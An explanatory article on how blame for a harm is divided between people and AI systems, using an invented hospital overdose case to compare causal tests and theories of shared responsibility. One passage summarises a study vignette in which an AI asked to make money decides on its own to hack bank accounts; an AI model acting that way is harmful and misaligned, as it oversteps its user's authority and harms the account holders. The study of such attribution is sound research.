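# Cut-Point Dependence: Dividing Blame Between Humans and AI Systems

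## One harm with several human and machine contributors

When people and AI systems cause a harm together, the blame each receives depends partly on how investigators divide up the harm's history. Investigators can trace the causes back one step or many, count a piece of software as one contributor or several, and either allow or rule out blaming the software itself. Each of these choices is a cut point. Cut-point dependence is a change in the blame assigned to a contributor when a cut point changes and the events stay the same. The term is a descriptive label, not the name of an established theory, although lawyers, philosophers, psychologists and safety engineers have worked on parts of the problem.

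The choices matter more as the number of contributors grows. In *Unravelling responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2025) say that AI aggravates the "problem of many hands", the difficulty of tracing responsibility fairly to individuals when many people have shaped an outcome. They add that machine-learning systems produce outputs without a complete set of explicit instructions, so even their makers are less sure what they will do than they would be with ordinary software.

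### The dosing case

In an invented example, the dosing case, a developer sells hospitals a prescribing assistant made up of a language model that reads patient records and a calculator that works out doses. The developer released it without testing how it converts units. One hospital that uses the assistant has switched off a separate program that flagged unusual doses. For one patient, the model passes the strength of a liquid medicine to the calculator in milligrams per decilitre, but the calculator treats the figure as milligrams per litre. A decilitre is a tenth of a litre, so the calculator treats the medicine as ten times weaker than it is, and the assistant recommends ten times the right volume. A nurse approves the recommendation, and the overdose injures the patient.

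People who accept these facts can still disagree about who is to blame, and much of their disagreement will come from where they make their cuts.

### Where the tracing stops

A ward manager who looks back only as far as the approval finds a nurse who let through ten times the right dose. A manager who looks back to the hospital's earlier decision finds a missing safeguard, and one who looks back to the product's release finds an untested conversion. An inquiry's stopping point is the earliest event it counts as a cause when assigning blame. Other events always came before it, such as managers setting the release date. The safety researcher Rasmussen, in *Event analysis and the problem of causality*, pointed out that finding the causes of an accident depends on a "pragmatic stop-rule", a practical rule for ending the search.

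Some safety engineers want investigators to trace causes a long way back. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, distinguishes the events that lead directly to a loss, the conditions that produced those events, and the systemic factors that let the conditions arise. In the dosing case these might be the overdose, the faulty conversion, and a company culture that put the release date ahead of testing. Leveson traces the explosion at the Texas City oil refinery past the operators, where an investigator could have stopped, to inadequate procedures, a control board that did not give the operators accurate information, and company audits that identified serious risks but led to no intervention. Tracing causes this far suits Leveson's aim of preventing accidents rather than assigning blame, because correcting a systemic factor can prevent many different accidents.

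A short search for causes tends to single out whoever was closest to the harm. After a self-driving Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018, only the safety driver was held criminally liable, although federal investigators had documented engineering failures. Porter and colleagues accept that the driver was negligent but object to the driver being the only one to answer for the death in a criminal court.

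### What counts as one contributor

The assistant, its parts and its maker can be listed as one contributor or several, a choice called the grouping. If "the vendor's system" is a single contributor, the nurse is one of three, alongside the system and the hospital. If the model, the calculator and the developer are listed separately, the nurse is one of five. Anyone who divides blame equally among contributors will then give the nurse a fifth instead of a third, and people who do no arithmetic may also blame the nurse less.

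Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found such a drift among British and American participants. In their story, a user asks an AI to make money, and the AI decides on its own to hack bank accounts. Participants who read about a single AI gave the user a mean blame rating of about 50 on a scale from 0 to 100. Other participants read that a language model had planned the theft and an "agentic tool", a component that carries out actions, had executed it, and they gave the user a mean rating of 28. Participants rated each contributor on a separate scale, so a high rating for the tool did not force a low one for the user.

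When the user had ordered the hacking outright, splitting the AI in two made almost no difference to ratings of the user. A further experiment added the AI's developer to the story, and ratings of the user fell there too. But participants also learned that the developer had skipped its security evaluations. Because that is new information about what happened, the result is weaker evidence about grouping alone.

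### Who may bear blame

Nurses on a break can blame the assistant for an error, but a judge cannot find it at fault in a verdict. The two settings have different eligible bearers, meaning the people, companies or systems to which a practice allows people to assign blame or fault. Porter and colleagues note that no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person. They also argue that AI systems are not moral agents because they cannot choose to act otherwise than they do. Other philosophers reach the same conclusion by arguing that AI systems lack sentience or understanding.

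Excluding the AI leaves open who receives the blame that people would have placed on it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as mock jurors in invented cases in which generative AI played a part in a harm. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI itself. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and divided the fault again without it. In 71 of the 97 first-round divisions that gave the AI some fault, jurors later moved part of the AI's share to the victim or the user instead of moving all of it to the deployer. In a real trial, a victim with a larger share of the fault usually recovers less money.

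Blame could shift to the nurse in the dosing case in the same way. Porter and colleagues discuss the worry that clinicians who follow faulty AI advice will become "liability sinks", absorbing all the liability because the nearest human is often the easiest to sue.

### Four senses of "responsible"

People who disagree about the dosing case may also mean different things by "responsible". Causal responsibility, the thinnest sense, means only that someone or something was a cause of the harm. The developer, the hospital, the assistant and the nurse all have it, at least on an ordinary understanding of what a cause is. Porter and colleagues ask whether an actor was *a* cause, and leave aside which cause was the most important. Causal responsibility alone does not establish blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of a person who flips a switch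 and sets off an explosion that they had no reason to expect.

For Porter and colleagues, a person is blameworthy, meaning they deserve blame, only if they acted voluntarily and fell short of a moral duty or of the care and respect that others can expect. The nurse is blameworthy if they approved the dose without questioning it and a careful nurse in that position would have questioned it.

Answerability comes before blame. A person or organisation is answerable for a harm when others can legitimately demand that it explain or justify its part, whether or not it turns out to deserve blame. *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009), an essay on criminal law by the philosopher Antony Duff, explains the idea with a damaged car. A driver who admits hitting a parked car owes the owner an explanation, and may have a good one, such as that a child ran into the road or that the steering of a well-maintained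 car suddenly failed. A driver who walks off without explaining has done something wrong even if the collision was nobody's fault. Similarly, the hospital owes the patient an account of why it switched off the second check, even if it had a good reason. Philosophers also use "answerability" in other senses, but this is the one that matters for the dosing case.

There are limits to what someone must answer for. If an intruder had approved the dose with the nurse's password, the nurse could deny having approved it, which is different from making an excuse for approving it.

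Legal liability is exposure to punishment or to an order to pay compensation, and it does not always match blame. A court might make the developer compensate the patient under a product-liability rule that requires no proof of carelessness. It might also find nobody liable for conduct that most people would condemn, because no legal duty covered it.

### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for being blameworthy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) explains. The control condition requires that the person acted with enough freedom. The knowledge, or epistemic, condition requires that the person was suitably aware of what they were doing, including its likely consequences and moral significance. Duff illustrates both conditions with visitors who break a vase but are not to blame for it. One visitor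 lacks control because a running child knocks them into the vase. Another opens a door onto the vase without knowing that somebody has just put it there.

Whether the nurse meets the conditions depends on details the story leaves out. The nurse has control over the outcome if there is time to look at a recommendation and the option to reject it, but much less if each approval gets only a few seconds. A nurse who knows the usual dose can see that ten times as much is wrong, but one who sees only a volume on a screen for an unfamiliar medicine may have no way to tell.

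The developer's case is more awkward because the developer did not know that the conversion was faulty. Ignorance often excuses, but most philosophers deny that it fully excuses people who are at fault for being ignorant. Holly Smith coined the term "benighting act" for the earlier act or omission that leaves someone culpably ignorant, and skipping the unit tests looks like one. It is less clear how much the developer had to foresee to be to blame for the injury. Some philosophers require a belief that this very kind of injury might follow, others require only a belief that someone might get hurt, and many ask only what the person could reasonably have foreseen. Michael Zimmerman and a few others are much stricter. They hold that the developer is to blame for skipping the tests only if it knew at the time that skipping them was wrong. If it did not, any blame has to be traced to a still earlier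 act.

So the stopping point can affect whether someone seems to meet the knowledge condition. An investigator who looks only at the day of the overdose finds that the developer didn't know about the error, but would have to go back to the weeks before release to find out why.

Some philosophers, called attributionists, do not accept the two conditions. They hold that a person can deserve blame for conduct that reflects their judgments or values, even if they did not control it. They would ask whether the skipped tests showed indifference to patients.

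### Harmless and troubling dependence

Much cut-point dependence is harmless. People who cut the history in different places are often asking different questions, so their conclusions can differ without anyone being mistaken. The hospital's safety team wants to know what to change, so it has good reason to go back as far as the untested software. A nursing board deciding whether this nurse practised competently may need to look at little beyond the bedside.

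Cut-point dependence is troubling when the same question gets different answers. Suppose two reviewers ask how much blame the nurse deserves. One reads a report about "the assistant", and the other reads a report about "the model and the calculator". The nurse had the same time, screen and training in both. If the second reviewer blames the nurse less, only the wording can explain it. Carro and Lagnado's comparison between one AI and two components is close to a real example, though the longer description may have led participants to infer more about how independently the AI was acting.

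The kinds of dependence can be hard to tell apart. In a case about a leaked manuscript, three of Nguyen and colleagues' mock jurors divided fault identically at first, but differently from one another once they could no longer blame the AI.

| Percentage of fault | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors, AI included | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| First juror, AI excluded | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
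| Second juror, AI excluded | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
| Third juror, AI excluded | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

The first juror can claim to have answered a new question about who should stand in for the AI, much as an employer pays for an employee's negligence. The second kept the remaining parties' shares in their old proportions, apart from rounding. The third is harder to defend, because the deployer's share fell by ten points and the victim's rose by fifteen, though neither had done anything different, and it is not obvious why removing the AI should affect how those two compare. In 26 of the 95 divisions that the researchers could test, fault shifted towards the victim or the user by more than proportional rescaling would explain. Some of these shifts may be ordinary second thoughts, which the study could not rule out because it had no comparison group that divided the fault twice with the AI included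 both times.

People can also exploit troubling dependence. The developer's lawyers will prefer an inquiry that stops at the nurse, and the hospital may find it convenient to talk about what "the AI" decided. Porter and colleagues warn that companies and institutions can hide behind an AI system's complexity and apparent independence in this way.

The dosing case can be changed so that the developer could not have foreseen the error and the nurse could not have caught it. The injury might then be a responsibility gap, a harm for which it seems someone ought to be responsible although no one meets the conditions for responsibility. People fear such gaps because injured patients would have no one they could rightly hold to account, and because those who build and deploy AI would have less reason to be careful.

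## Joint causation, overdetermination and pre-emption

People usually blame someone for an injury only if that person helped to cause it. The nurse in the dosing case plainly did, since nothing would have reached the patient without the nurse's approval. Small changes to the story make it much harder to say whether the nurse or the assistant caused the overdose. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have devised tests for such cases, but the tests give different results.

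### Three versions of the dosing case

In the original story, the assistant recommends ten times the right volume and the nurse approves it. This is joint causation because each event is necessary for the overdose and the two together are sufficient, given background conditions such as a supply of the medicine and working equipment.

In a second version, suppose the hospital lets the assistant send its orders straight to an infusion pump. The nurse, working separately, makes the same mistake about units and types the same tenfold dose into the pump. The two orders arrive at the same instant, and the pump treats matching orders as one, so it gives the dose once. Either order alone would have produced the same overdose. This is overdetermination, in which each of two events is sufficient for an outcome, so neither is necessary.

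The third version differs only in timing. The nurse's order arrives a minute after the assistant's, when the pump has already given the dose, so the pump discards the nurse's as a duplicate. This is pre-emption, because the assistant's order causes the overdose before the nurse's order, which would otherwise have caused it, can take effect.

### The but-for test

Common-law courts have long used the but-for test. An event is a but-for cause if the outcome would not have occurred without it.

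The but-for test works well in the original story. Without the wrong recommendation, the nurse has nothing wrong to approve, and without the approval, the dose never reaches the patient. An outcome can have any number of but-for causes, so the hospital's decision to switch off the dose-flagging program is one too if a flag would have stopped the nurse.

In the overdetermined version there seem to be no but-for causes, because either order would deliver the overdose without the other. The test fails here because the investigator removes only one order at a time. Removing both prevents the overdose. So the way events are grouped can matter before anyone has assigned blame. An investigator finds a but-for cause if they treat the two orders as one contributor, "the ward's instructions to the pump", but not if they list them separately.

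Pre-emption is a bigger problem for the test, because most people have no doubt about what caused the harm. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, give the example of two fires advancing on a house. Many juries would treat the fire that burned the house down as the cause, even if the other fire would certainly have destroyed it. Similarly, the assistant's order caused the overdose, but without that order the patient would have received the same overdose a minute later.

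A defender of the but-for test could reply that an overdose at 10:00 is a different event from an overdose at 10:01, and that the earlier one would not have happened without the assistant. But then a colleague who delayed the pump for a minute by asking a question would also be a cause of the overdose that followed. The reply also doesn't help with overdetermination, because removing one order in those cases doesn't change anything about the overdose, including its time.

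The philosopher David Lewis proposed a better repair in 1973. An event can be a cause if a chain of but-for links connects it to the outcome, even when the outcome does not depend on it directly. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, illustrates this with two children throwing stones at a window, and the same reasoning applies to the ward. Suppose the nurse watches the assistant's screen and will type in the dose only if the assistant sends nothing. The assistant sends the wrong order, so the nurse types nothing. The overdose does not depend on the assistant sending the order, because the nurse would otherwise have typed in the dose. But the signal in the cable depends on the assistant sending the order, and the overdose depends on the signal. If the signal had been lost on the way, the nurse would still have seen an order on the screen and typed nothing, so there would have been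 no overdose.

The repair fails once the nurse's order is already on its way, as in the third version, and it does not solve overdetermination. Chains can also count too many things as causes. Suppose a pharmacist notices the wrong recommendation and stops the dose. The recommendation prompts the pharmacist to act, and the pharmacist's action keeps the patient safe, so on Lewis's account the assistant's error is a cause of the patient's safety. Few people would accept that.

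### Parts of a sufficient set

Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, considered experts who conclude that a short circuit caused a house fire. They know that the short circuit wasn't necessary, because an overturned oil stove could also have started a fire. They also know that it wasn't sufficient, because the fire needed flammable material nearby and no sprinkler in the right place. They mean that the short circuit was an indispensable part of a set of conditions that together were enough to cause the fire. Mackie called such a part an INUS condition: an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient.

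Formally, A is an INUS condition of an outcome P when "(A and X) or Y" is necessary and sufficient for P, but neither A nor X is sufficient by itself. In the original dosing story, A could be the wrong recommendation, X could be the nurse's approval and a supply of the medicine, and Y could be all the other ways patients get overdoses, such as a mislabelled bottle. Strevens (2007) notes in *Mackie Remixed* that Mackie later replaced "necessary part" with "non-redundant part". The change allows for cases where something else could have taken the part's place.

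An INUS condition is not necessarily a cause. On Mackie's account, someone who says that A caused P usually also claims that A happened, that the other conditions in its set were present, and that no other sufficient set without A was complete. Mackie also allows for events that suffice by themselves, so his account can cover the two orders to the pump.

In the original story the recommendation and the approval both qualify. In the overdetermined version neither order does, because either would have been enough without the other. Mackie considered a firing squad that puts two bullets through a man's heart at the same moment. Neither bullet was necessary for the death, though it was necessary that at least one of them struck. Mackie did not think this a defect in the analysis. People hesitate to say that either bullet caused the death, and they are "free to decide" whether to adopt a rule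 that counts both.

In the pre-emption case, the assistant's order is the cause, as expected. The nurse's order could produce an overdose only if the pump had not already given the dose. The assistant's order removed that condition, so the set of conditions that included the nurse's order was never complete.

Mackie added that people look for causes against a background, called a causal field. Someone who asks why a ward had an overdose today, after months without a dose check, is treating the missing check as background, so it cannot be part of the answer. Someone who asks why this hospital had an overdose when others did not can name the missing check as a cause. In Mackie's view, it is generally arbitrary whether people treat a feature as background or as a possible cause, as long as they don't treat it as both at once.

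### The NESS test

In the 1980s, the scholar Richard Wright developed a legal test closely related to Mackie's, building on the work of H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. It counts an event as a cause if the event was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* (NESS) of conditions. The investigator finds a set of actual conditions that includes the event and was enough to produce the outcome, then removes the event. If the remaining conditions are no longer enough, the event was a cause.

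Unlike the but-for test, NESS lets the investigator ignore everything outside the chosen set. In the overdetermined version, the investigator can choose a set that contains the assistant's order and a working pump but leaves out the nurse's order. That set is sufficient for the overdose, but a working pump alone is not, so the assistant's order is a cause. The nurse's order is a cause for the same reason. Both orders count as causes because NESS drops Mackie's requirement that no rival set was complete. Wright (2021), in *Identifying and Assigning Liability Among Multiple Legally Responsible Causes*, reports that academics generally accept NESS and that courts increasingly do so once they know about it, though Wright is its leading advocate.

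Pre-emption is a harder case. The nurse's order and a working pump look like a sufficient set, and the set is not sufficient without the order. By that reasoning, the nurse's order caused an overdose even though the pump discarded the order. Wright's answer, as Beckers (2020) explains in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, is that the set must be causally sufficient, meaning that every condition the relevant causal law requires must have been met. The nurse's set was incomplete because one of those conditions is that the pump has not already given the dose, and it had.

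The answer works only for an investigator who already knows what the pump did with the second order. Neyers (2004), in *Loss of a Chance et al*, a message to a legal discussion list, made the same point about a victim who is poisoned and then shot before the poison can act. Lawyers have to decide whether the causes overlapped or one pre-empted the other before they can apply NESS.

Beckers formalized NESS and found another difficulty. Under the test, if one event is a NESS cause of a second, and the second of a third, the first is also a cause of the third. Suppose that in the third version the assistant had sent nothing. With no earlier order to carry out, the pump would have carried out the nurse's. Each step passes the test, so the assistant's silence counts as a cause of an overdose that the nurse ordered.

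Beckers proposes comparing the routes by which events lead to an outcome. An event counts as a cause only if its alternative would not have produced the same outcome along the same route or part of it. When the assistant stays silent, the overdose takes two steps. The pump does not carry out an order from the assistant, and then it carries out the nurse's. If the assistant had sent its order, the overdose would have happened at the first step, so the silence is not a cause. Sending the order is still a cause, because without it the overdose would have needed the second step as well.

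### Structural equations

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl based their definition on structural equations. Each event has a variable, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and an equation showing how that variable depends on others. To find out what would have happened otherwise, the investigator replaces one equation with a chosen value and recalculates the rest. If O is the overdose, A the assistant's error and N the nurse's act, then O = A *and* N in the original story, and O = A *or* N in the overdetermined version.

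The definition exists in several versions. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the simplest, which has three requirements:

1. The candidate cause and the outcome both happened.
2. With some other variables held at the values they actually had (possibly none), changing the candidate makes the outcome disappear.
3. The candidate contains nothing superfluous. Dropping a match may be a cause of a fire, but dropping a match and sneezing is not.

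An investigator who holds no other variables fixed is using the but-for test, so the recommendation and the approval are both causes in the original story.

Pre-emption needs a more detailed model, because O = A *or* N treats the two orders alike and leaves out what the pump did with them. Adapting Halpern's model of two children throwing rocks at a bottle gives these equations:

- A = 1: the assistant sends the wrong order.
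- N = 1: the nurse sends the wrong order.
- PA = A: the pump carries out the assistant's order if there is one.
- PN = N *and not* PA: the pump carries out the nurse's order only if it has not carried out the assistant's.
- O = PA *or* PN: the patient gets an overdose if the pump carries out either order.

The pump did not carry out the nurse's order, so the actual value of PN was 0. If the investigator holds PN at 0 and changes A to 0, then PA and O also become 0, so the assistant's order is a cause. Changing N to 0 does not prevent the overdose, whatever else the investigator holds at its actual value, because the pump still carries out the assistant's order. The nurse's order is therefore not a cause.

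In the overdetermined version, holding N at its actual value of 1 guarantees the overdose, so preventing it requires changing both A and N. Under the 2015 definition, the cause is therefore the pair of orders, and each order is only "part of a cause". Halpern and Pearl's earlier definitions also let the investigator give other variables values they did not actually have, within limits meant to protect the process that really took place. When N is set to 0, the overdose depends on A, so each order is a cause in its own right. Halpern thinks that treating joint causation and overdetermination differently is arguably an advantage of the 2015 definition.

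| Test | Original story: both needed | Overdetermination: either suffices | Pre-emption: assistant's order first |
|---|---|---|---|
| But-for | Both are causes | Neither | Neither |
| INUS, with Mackie's further claims | Both | Neither | Assistant's order only |
| NESS | Both | Both | Assistant's order only |
| Halpern-Pearl, earlier versions | Both | Both | Assistant's order only |
| Halpern-Pearl, 2015 version | Both | The pair; each order is part of a cause | Assistant's order only |

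The last column applies to an investigator who knows that the pump discarded the nurse's order and, for the Halpern-Pearl versions, has included this in the model. Halpern and Pearl accept that two models of the same events can give different causes.

Everyone who uses these tests can agree about what would have happened with one order, with the other, and with neither, yet they disagree about what counts as a "cause" in cases of overdetermination. Hitchcock concludes that no definition so far matches all of people's judgements, and suggests that the idea of an actual cause may be partly subjective, as the idea of justice may be. Even if it is, the underlying facts are not. In the overdetermined version, a vendor who says its product made no difference and a patient who says the product caused the injury may both have the facts right.

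### When a person and a safeguard both fail

Failures to act are harder. Suppose the pump will halt an order only if it receives two stop signals within five seconds of each other, one from an automatic dose checker and one from the nurse. The hospital chose this design so that a single false alarm could not interrupt vital treatment. The assistant sends the tenfold dose. The checker crashes and sends no signal, and the nurse, who is looking at a phone, doesn't press the button, but neither signal alone would have stopped the pump.

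This is a case of overdetermination, since either failure was enough to let the overdose go ahead. In the earlier versions an investigator could check which order the pump carried out, but no physical process runs from an unpressed button to the patient, so there is no comparable check here.

In *How to Be Responsible for Something Without Causing It*, Sartorio (2004) uses a pair of cases like this to argue that people can be responsible for outcomes that none of their acts or omissions caused. In Two Buttons, a dangerous chemical leaks at a plant, and the room must be sealed at once to prevent an explosion. To seal it, two workers in different rooms, say Ana and Ben, must press their buttons at the same moment, but they cannot contact each other. Each decides to keep reading a magazine, and the plant explodes. In Two Buttons–One Stuck, a machine is set to press Ben's button, but the button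 jams. Ana keeps reading, as before.

The argument has three premises:

1. Ana is responsible for the explosion in Two Buttons.
2. Ana's failure to press did not cause the explosion when the other button was stuck.
3. If it did not cause the explosion then, it did not cause it in Two Buttons either.

Since nothing else that Ana did or omitted caused the explosion, Ana is responsible for it without having caused it.

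If we denied the first premise and held Ana responsible only for not trying, we would have to say the same of Ben. Neither would then be responsible for the explosion, even though it happened because both behaved badly, and Sartorio finds that unacceptable.

Sartorio defends the second premise by warning that, without it, too many omissions would count as causes. If Ana's failure to press is a cause even though pressing would have been useless, then so is a bystander's failure to save a drowning child whom sharks had already put out of reach. Almost any omission could then count as a cause. For example, someone's leaving an umbrella at home in Wisconsin could be a cause of a plant's death in Argentina, because the plant would have lived if the person had carried the umbrella and a friend had been disposed to respond by flying out to water the plant.

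The third premise is based on the idea that Ana's causal powers cannot depend on whether a person or a machine is in the other room. If two rocks hit a window together, what one rock did doesn't depend on whether a person or an automatic catapult threw the other. The tests in the table are all consistent with this, because none of them distinguishes human failures from mechanical ones.

A supporter of NESS can resist the second premise, since each failure was enough to defeat the safeguard, but would still have to deal with the flood. Wright offers a way to limit it. In *Causation (Contribution) and the “No Worse Off” Limitation on Liability*, Wright explains that omissions usually contribute to a result by causing the failure of a process that would have prevented it. In an email about a driver who never tried the defective brakes of a rental car, Wright adds that only the first omission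 to defeat such a process irretrievably is a cause, because nobody can cause the failure of a process that has already failed. This rule doesn't help when the failures are simultaneous, as Ana's and Ben's are, because neither came first. Even when they are not simultaneous, people may disagree about the order. In *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers*, Fischer finds that legal theorists' discussions of such cases sometimes rest on ambiguous assumptions about causal structure, and recommends using causal models to make those assumptions explicit.

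If neither worker's failure caused the explosion, something else about the buttons must have. Sartorio proposes that the cause was the failure of the two buttons to go down together, which occurs whenever at least one worker fails to press. The explosion happens if and only if this condition holds. Sartorio then loosens the rule that people are responsible only for what they cause. Under the new rule, people are responsible for an outcome only if they are responsible for something that caused it. Ana and Ben are each responsible for the joint failure, and through it for the explosion.

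However, Sartorio thinks that when the second button jams, Ana is responsible for failing to try to prevent the explosion, but not for the explosion itself. Ana is lucky that the other failure was mechanical. Sartorio does not explain exactly why a mechanical failure has this effect.

The difference matters for the dosing case. If two nurses had ignored their stop buttons, both would be responsible for the injury. If a hospital replaces one of them with a dose checker and the checker crashes, the remaining nurse is responsible only for not trying, even though that nurse's conduct is the same in both cases. The answer could change again if the checker crashed because a technician carelessly skipped an update. Sartorio held Ana and Ben responsible because the explosion depended entirely on people behaving badly, and that reason seems to cover the nurse as well if the safeguard also failed because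 someone behaved badly. Whether the nurse is responsible for the injury would then depend on whether the inquiry into the checker stops at the crash or goes back to the technician.

### Acts that make a difference only together

The puzzle also arises when people act instead of failing to act. In one example, a runaway trolley is heading for someone trapped on the main track, but a break in the track will derail it first. One person, who knows about the break and wants the victim dead, sends the trolley down a side track that rejoins the main track between the break and the victim. At the same time, a second person, who also wants the victim dead and doesn't know about the first, repairs the break. The trolley takes the side track and kills the victim.

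Either act alone would have been enough to kill the victim. But once the track was repaired, the switch changed only the trolley's route, and the trolley never ran over the repaired section. Each person can say that their own act made no difference to the death, yet the victim would have lived if both had behaved decently.

One solution again treats an either-or fact as the cause, so that the victim died because at least one of them acted. Mackie made a similar point about the two bullets. The 2015 Halpern-Pearl definition picks out the pair of acts instead. This is closer to the first solution than it sounds, because the investigator tests the pair by taking away both acts, which is the same as taking away the fact that at least one occurred.

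Either-or causes need some restriction. When a child's rock breaks a window just before another child's rock would have, the window would have survived only if neither had thrown. "At least one of them threw" therefore fits the outcome more closely than "the first child threw", yet only the first child is to blame. The philosopher Stephen Yablo would not count such either-or facts as causes because they are too unnatural. But a complete ban would also exclude failures to act, because failing to rescue a swimmer amounts to reading on the beach, or buying an ice cream, or doing any of countless other things.

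A more modest proposal is to use either-or causes only when no individual contribution explains the outcome. In the pre-emption version of the dosing case, an investigator can stop at the assistant's order. When the checker and the nurse both fail, neither failure alone explains why the pump kept running, so the investigator turns to the joint failure. The drawback is that investigators must already be able to recognise a good individual explanation, much as lawyers must recognise pre-emption before they can apply NESS.

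### Sets of events and single sequences

In every version, the overdose depends on a set of events and how they combine, which a single sequence of events, each leading to the next, cannot represent. In the original story, the untested release led to the faulty conversion, then the recommendation, the approval and the overdose, but the nurse's approval also depended on the nurse's attention and the missing warning, neither of which came from the recommendation. In the overdetermined version, neither order led to the other, so the two cannot be placed in one sequence. In the pre-emption version, a sequence through the assistant's order shows what produced the overdose but omits the nurse's order, which is why the patient would have been injured anyway.

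Halpern and Pearl instead draw a network, with a point for each variable and an arrow from it to every variable that depends on it, so several arrows can meet at the overdose. Hitchcock points out that the equations contain more information than the drawing. In their simplest form, joint causation and overdetermination both have one arrow to the overdose from the assistant's error and another from the nurse's act, and only the equation shows whether both were needed to cause the overdose.

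## Whether blame comes in shares

People often talk about sharing out blame, as if every injury came with a fixed amount of it. If it did, any blame assigned to the developer in the dosing case would reduce the nurse's by the same amount. Some therapists use the same idea to relieve guilt. They ask patients to draw a pie chart of everyone responsible for a painful event, so they can see that their own slice is smaller than they thought.

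### The pie fallacy

In 1985, Michael Zimmerman rejected the idea that blame for an outcome is a fixed total to be divided among those responsible, which its critics call the pie fallacy. He denied that each person is less responsible just because others are responsible too. Otherwise, wrongdoers could reduce their own responsibility by inviting friends to take part.

People seem prone to the fallacy. *Responsibility as an Obstacle to Good Policy*, a paper on illnesses linked to lifestyle, gives the example of someone who deliberately puts temptation in front of a recovering alcoholic. The tempter is responsible for some of the harm that follows, but that doesn't make the drinker any less responsible for it. The paper adds that people still tend to hold one person less responsible once they find that someone else was responsible too. Carro and Lagnado's participants may have been doing this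 when they blamed the user less after reading about two AI components.

Opponents of the fixed total can instead adopt Individualism, the principle that a person's responsibility for an outcome depends only on facts about that person, the outcome and the relations between the two. Other people can still bring those facts about. If someone drugs the nurse, who then approves the overdose in a stupor, the nurse is not responsible, because the nurse had no control. A gas leak that caused the same stupor would equally excuse the nurse, even though nobody would be responsible for drugging the nurse.

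A person's responsibility for an outcome depends on their control, their knowledge and how much their act contributed to it. Someone can be responsible in this sense without being to blame. A person who diverts a runaway trolley from a hundred people towards one is responsible for that one death, but probably deserves praise. So even if the nurse is fully responsible for the overdose, how much blame the nurse deserves also depends on the nurse's duties.

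### One bullet or two

Rejecting the fixed total does not settle whether extra contributors ever reduce a person's responsibility. Philosophers have tested this with three shootings:

- One Assassin: an assassin shoots a victim, and the bullet is enough to kill.
- Two Assassins: a second assassin, acting independently, shoots at the same moment. Either bullet would have been enough.
- Hardy Victim: both assassins shoot, but the victim is unusually tough and dies only because both bullets hit. Neither assassin knew this.

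Two Assassins is a case of overdetermination, like the two orders that reach the pump together, and Hardy Victim is a case of joint causation, like the original dosing story.

Zimmerman thought the first assassin was equally responsible in all three cases. No shot is enough by itself, since even a lone assassin relies on there being no wall in the way and no bulletproof vest. In Hardy Victim, the assassin also relies on another person's shot, and Zimmerman saw no reason why that should matter.

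Others agree about Two Assassins but not about Hardy Victim. They rely on the philosopher Alex Kaiserman's account of causation, which *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute* (Baron, Beebee and colleagues, 2025) explains by comparing it to surrounding a tree. If Alice and Bob surround a tree together, neither can have surrounded it more than the other, but one can have contributed more to surrounding it. On this contribution view, each shot in Two Assassins was a complete cause of the death. In Hardy Victim the shots caused the death only together, so each assassin merely contributed to it and is less responsible than a lone assassin would be.

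This is compatible with Individualism, because the other contributor need not be a person. If the second bullet had come from a gun that went off by itself on a shelf, the assassin would be just as responsible as in Hardy Victim. The same goes for the nurse, who only contributed to the overdose even if the assistant cannot be responsible for anything. Nobody has to take on the assistant's share of the blame, because there is no total to divide. The contribution view differs here from Sartorio's treatment of the two buttons, in which it matters a great deal whether a person or a machine caused the other safeguard to fail.

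### Proportionality

Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, starts from a principle called Proportionality. Under this principle, if everything else is equal, including intentions and duties, a person's moral responsibility for an outcome is proportionate to how much they actually contributed to causing it. This makes responsibility partly a matter of luck because, for example, assassins can't control how tough their victim is.

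People can measure contributions in ways that give opposite results. If causing a death means producing it, for example by transferring energy to the victim, then each bullet in Two Assassins produced the whole death and each bullet in Hardy Victim produced half of it. But if causing means making a difference, each assassin contributed more in Hardy Victim, where the victim would have lived if either had held fire.

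Bernstein supports the second way of thinking with an example in which five soldiers must all press their buttons to launch a weapon at a group of children. Four press and one refuses, so the weapon doesn't launch. The soldier who refuses seems to be the hero, which suggests that each press would have mattered as much as a lone soldier's. In another example, a hundred assassins each press a button that would have been enough on its own to fire a missile at the victim. Many people feel that having so many assassins makes each one less responsible.

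| How responsible is each assassin, compared with a lone assassin? | Two Assassins | Hardy Victim |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmerman | Equally | Equally |
| Contribution view | Equally | Less |
| Proportionality, if causing is producing | Equally | Less |
| Proportionality, if causing is making a difference | Less | Equally |

In the original dosing story, the nurse's lawyer would want to measure production, because the nurse's approval only partly produced the outcome. If the nurse and the assistant had each sent the pump an order that was sufficient on its own, the lawyer would do better to argue that the nurse made no difference.

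Bernstein takes neither side, and doubts that any leading theory of causation measures the kind of contribution that matters morally. A scientist who hoists a weapon onto a launch pad for a test transfers far more energy to it than a politician who sneaks in and presses the launch button, yet the politician seems more responsible. Energy transfer also can't measure the contribution of an omission, such as the hospital's failure to run a dose check. A simple but-for theory doesn't allow for degrees of causation, because an outcome either depends on an event or does not.

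Defenders of Proportionality have replied that responsibility depends on only one of these measures, how close an act came to being sufficient for the outcome. Suppose it takes ten units of a chemical to kill all the fish in a river, and one company dumps nine units while another dumps one. Both acts were necessary, so measuring contributions by closeness to necessity ranks the companies equally, although the first seems much more responsible. Measuring by closeness to sufficiency ranks the first company higher, because nine units are much closer to being enough than one is.

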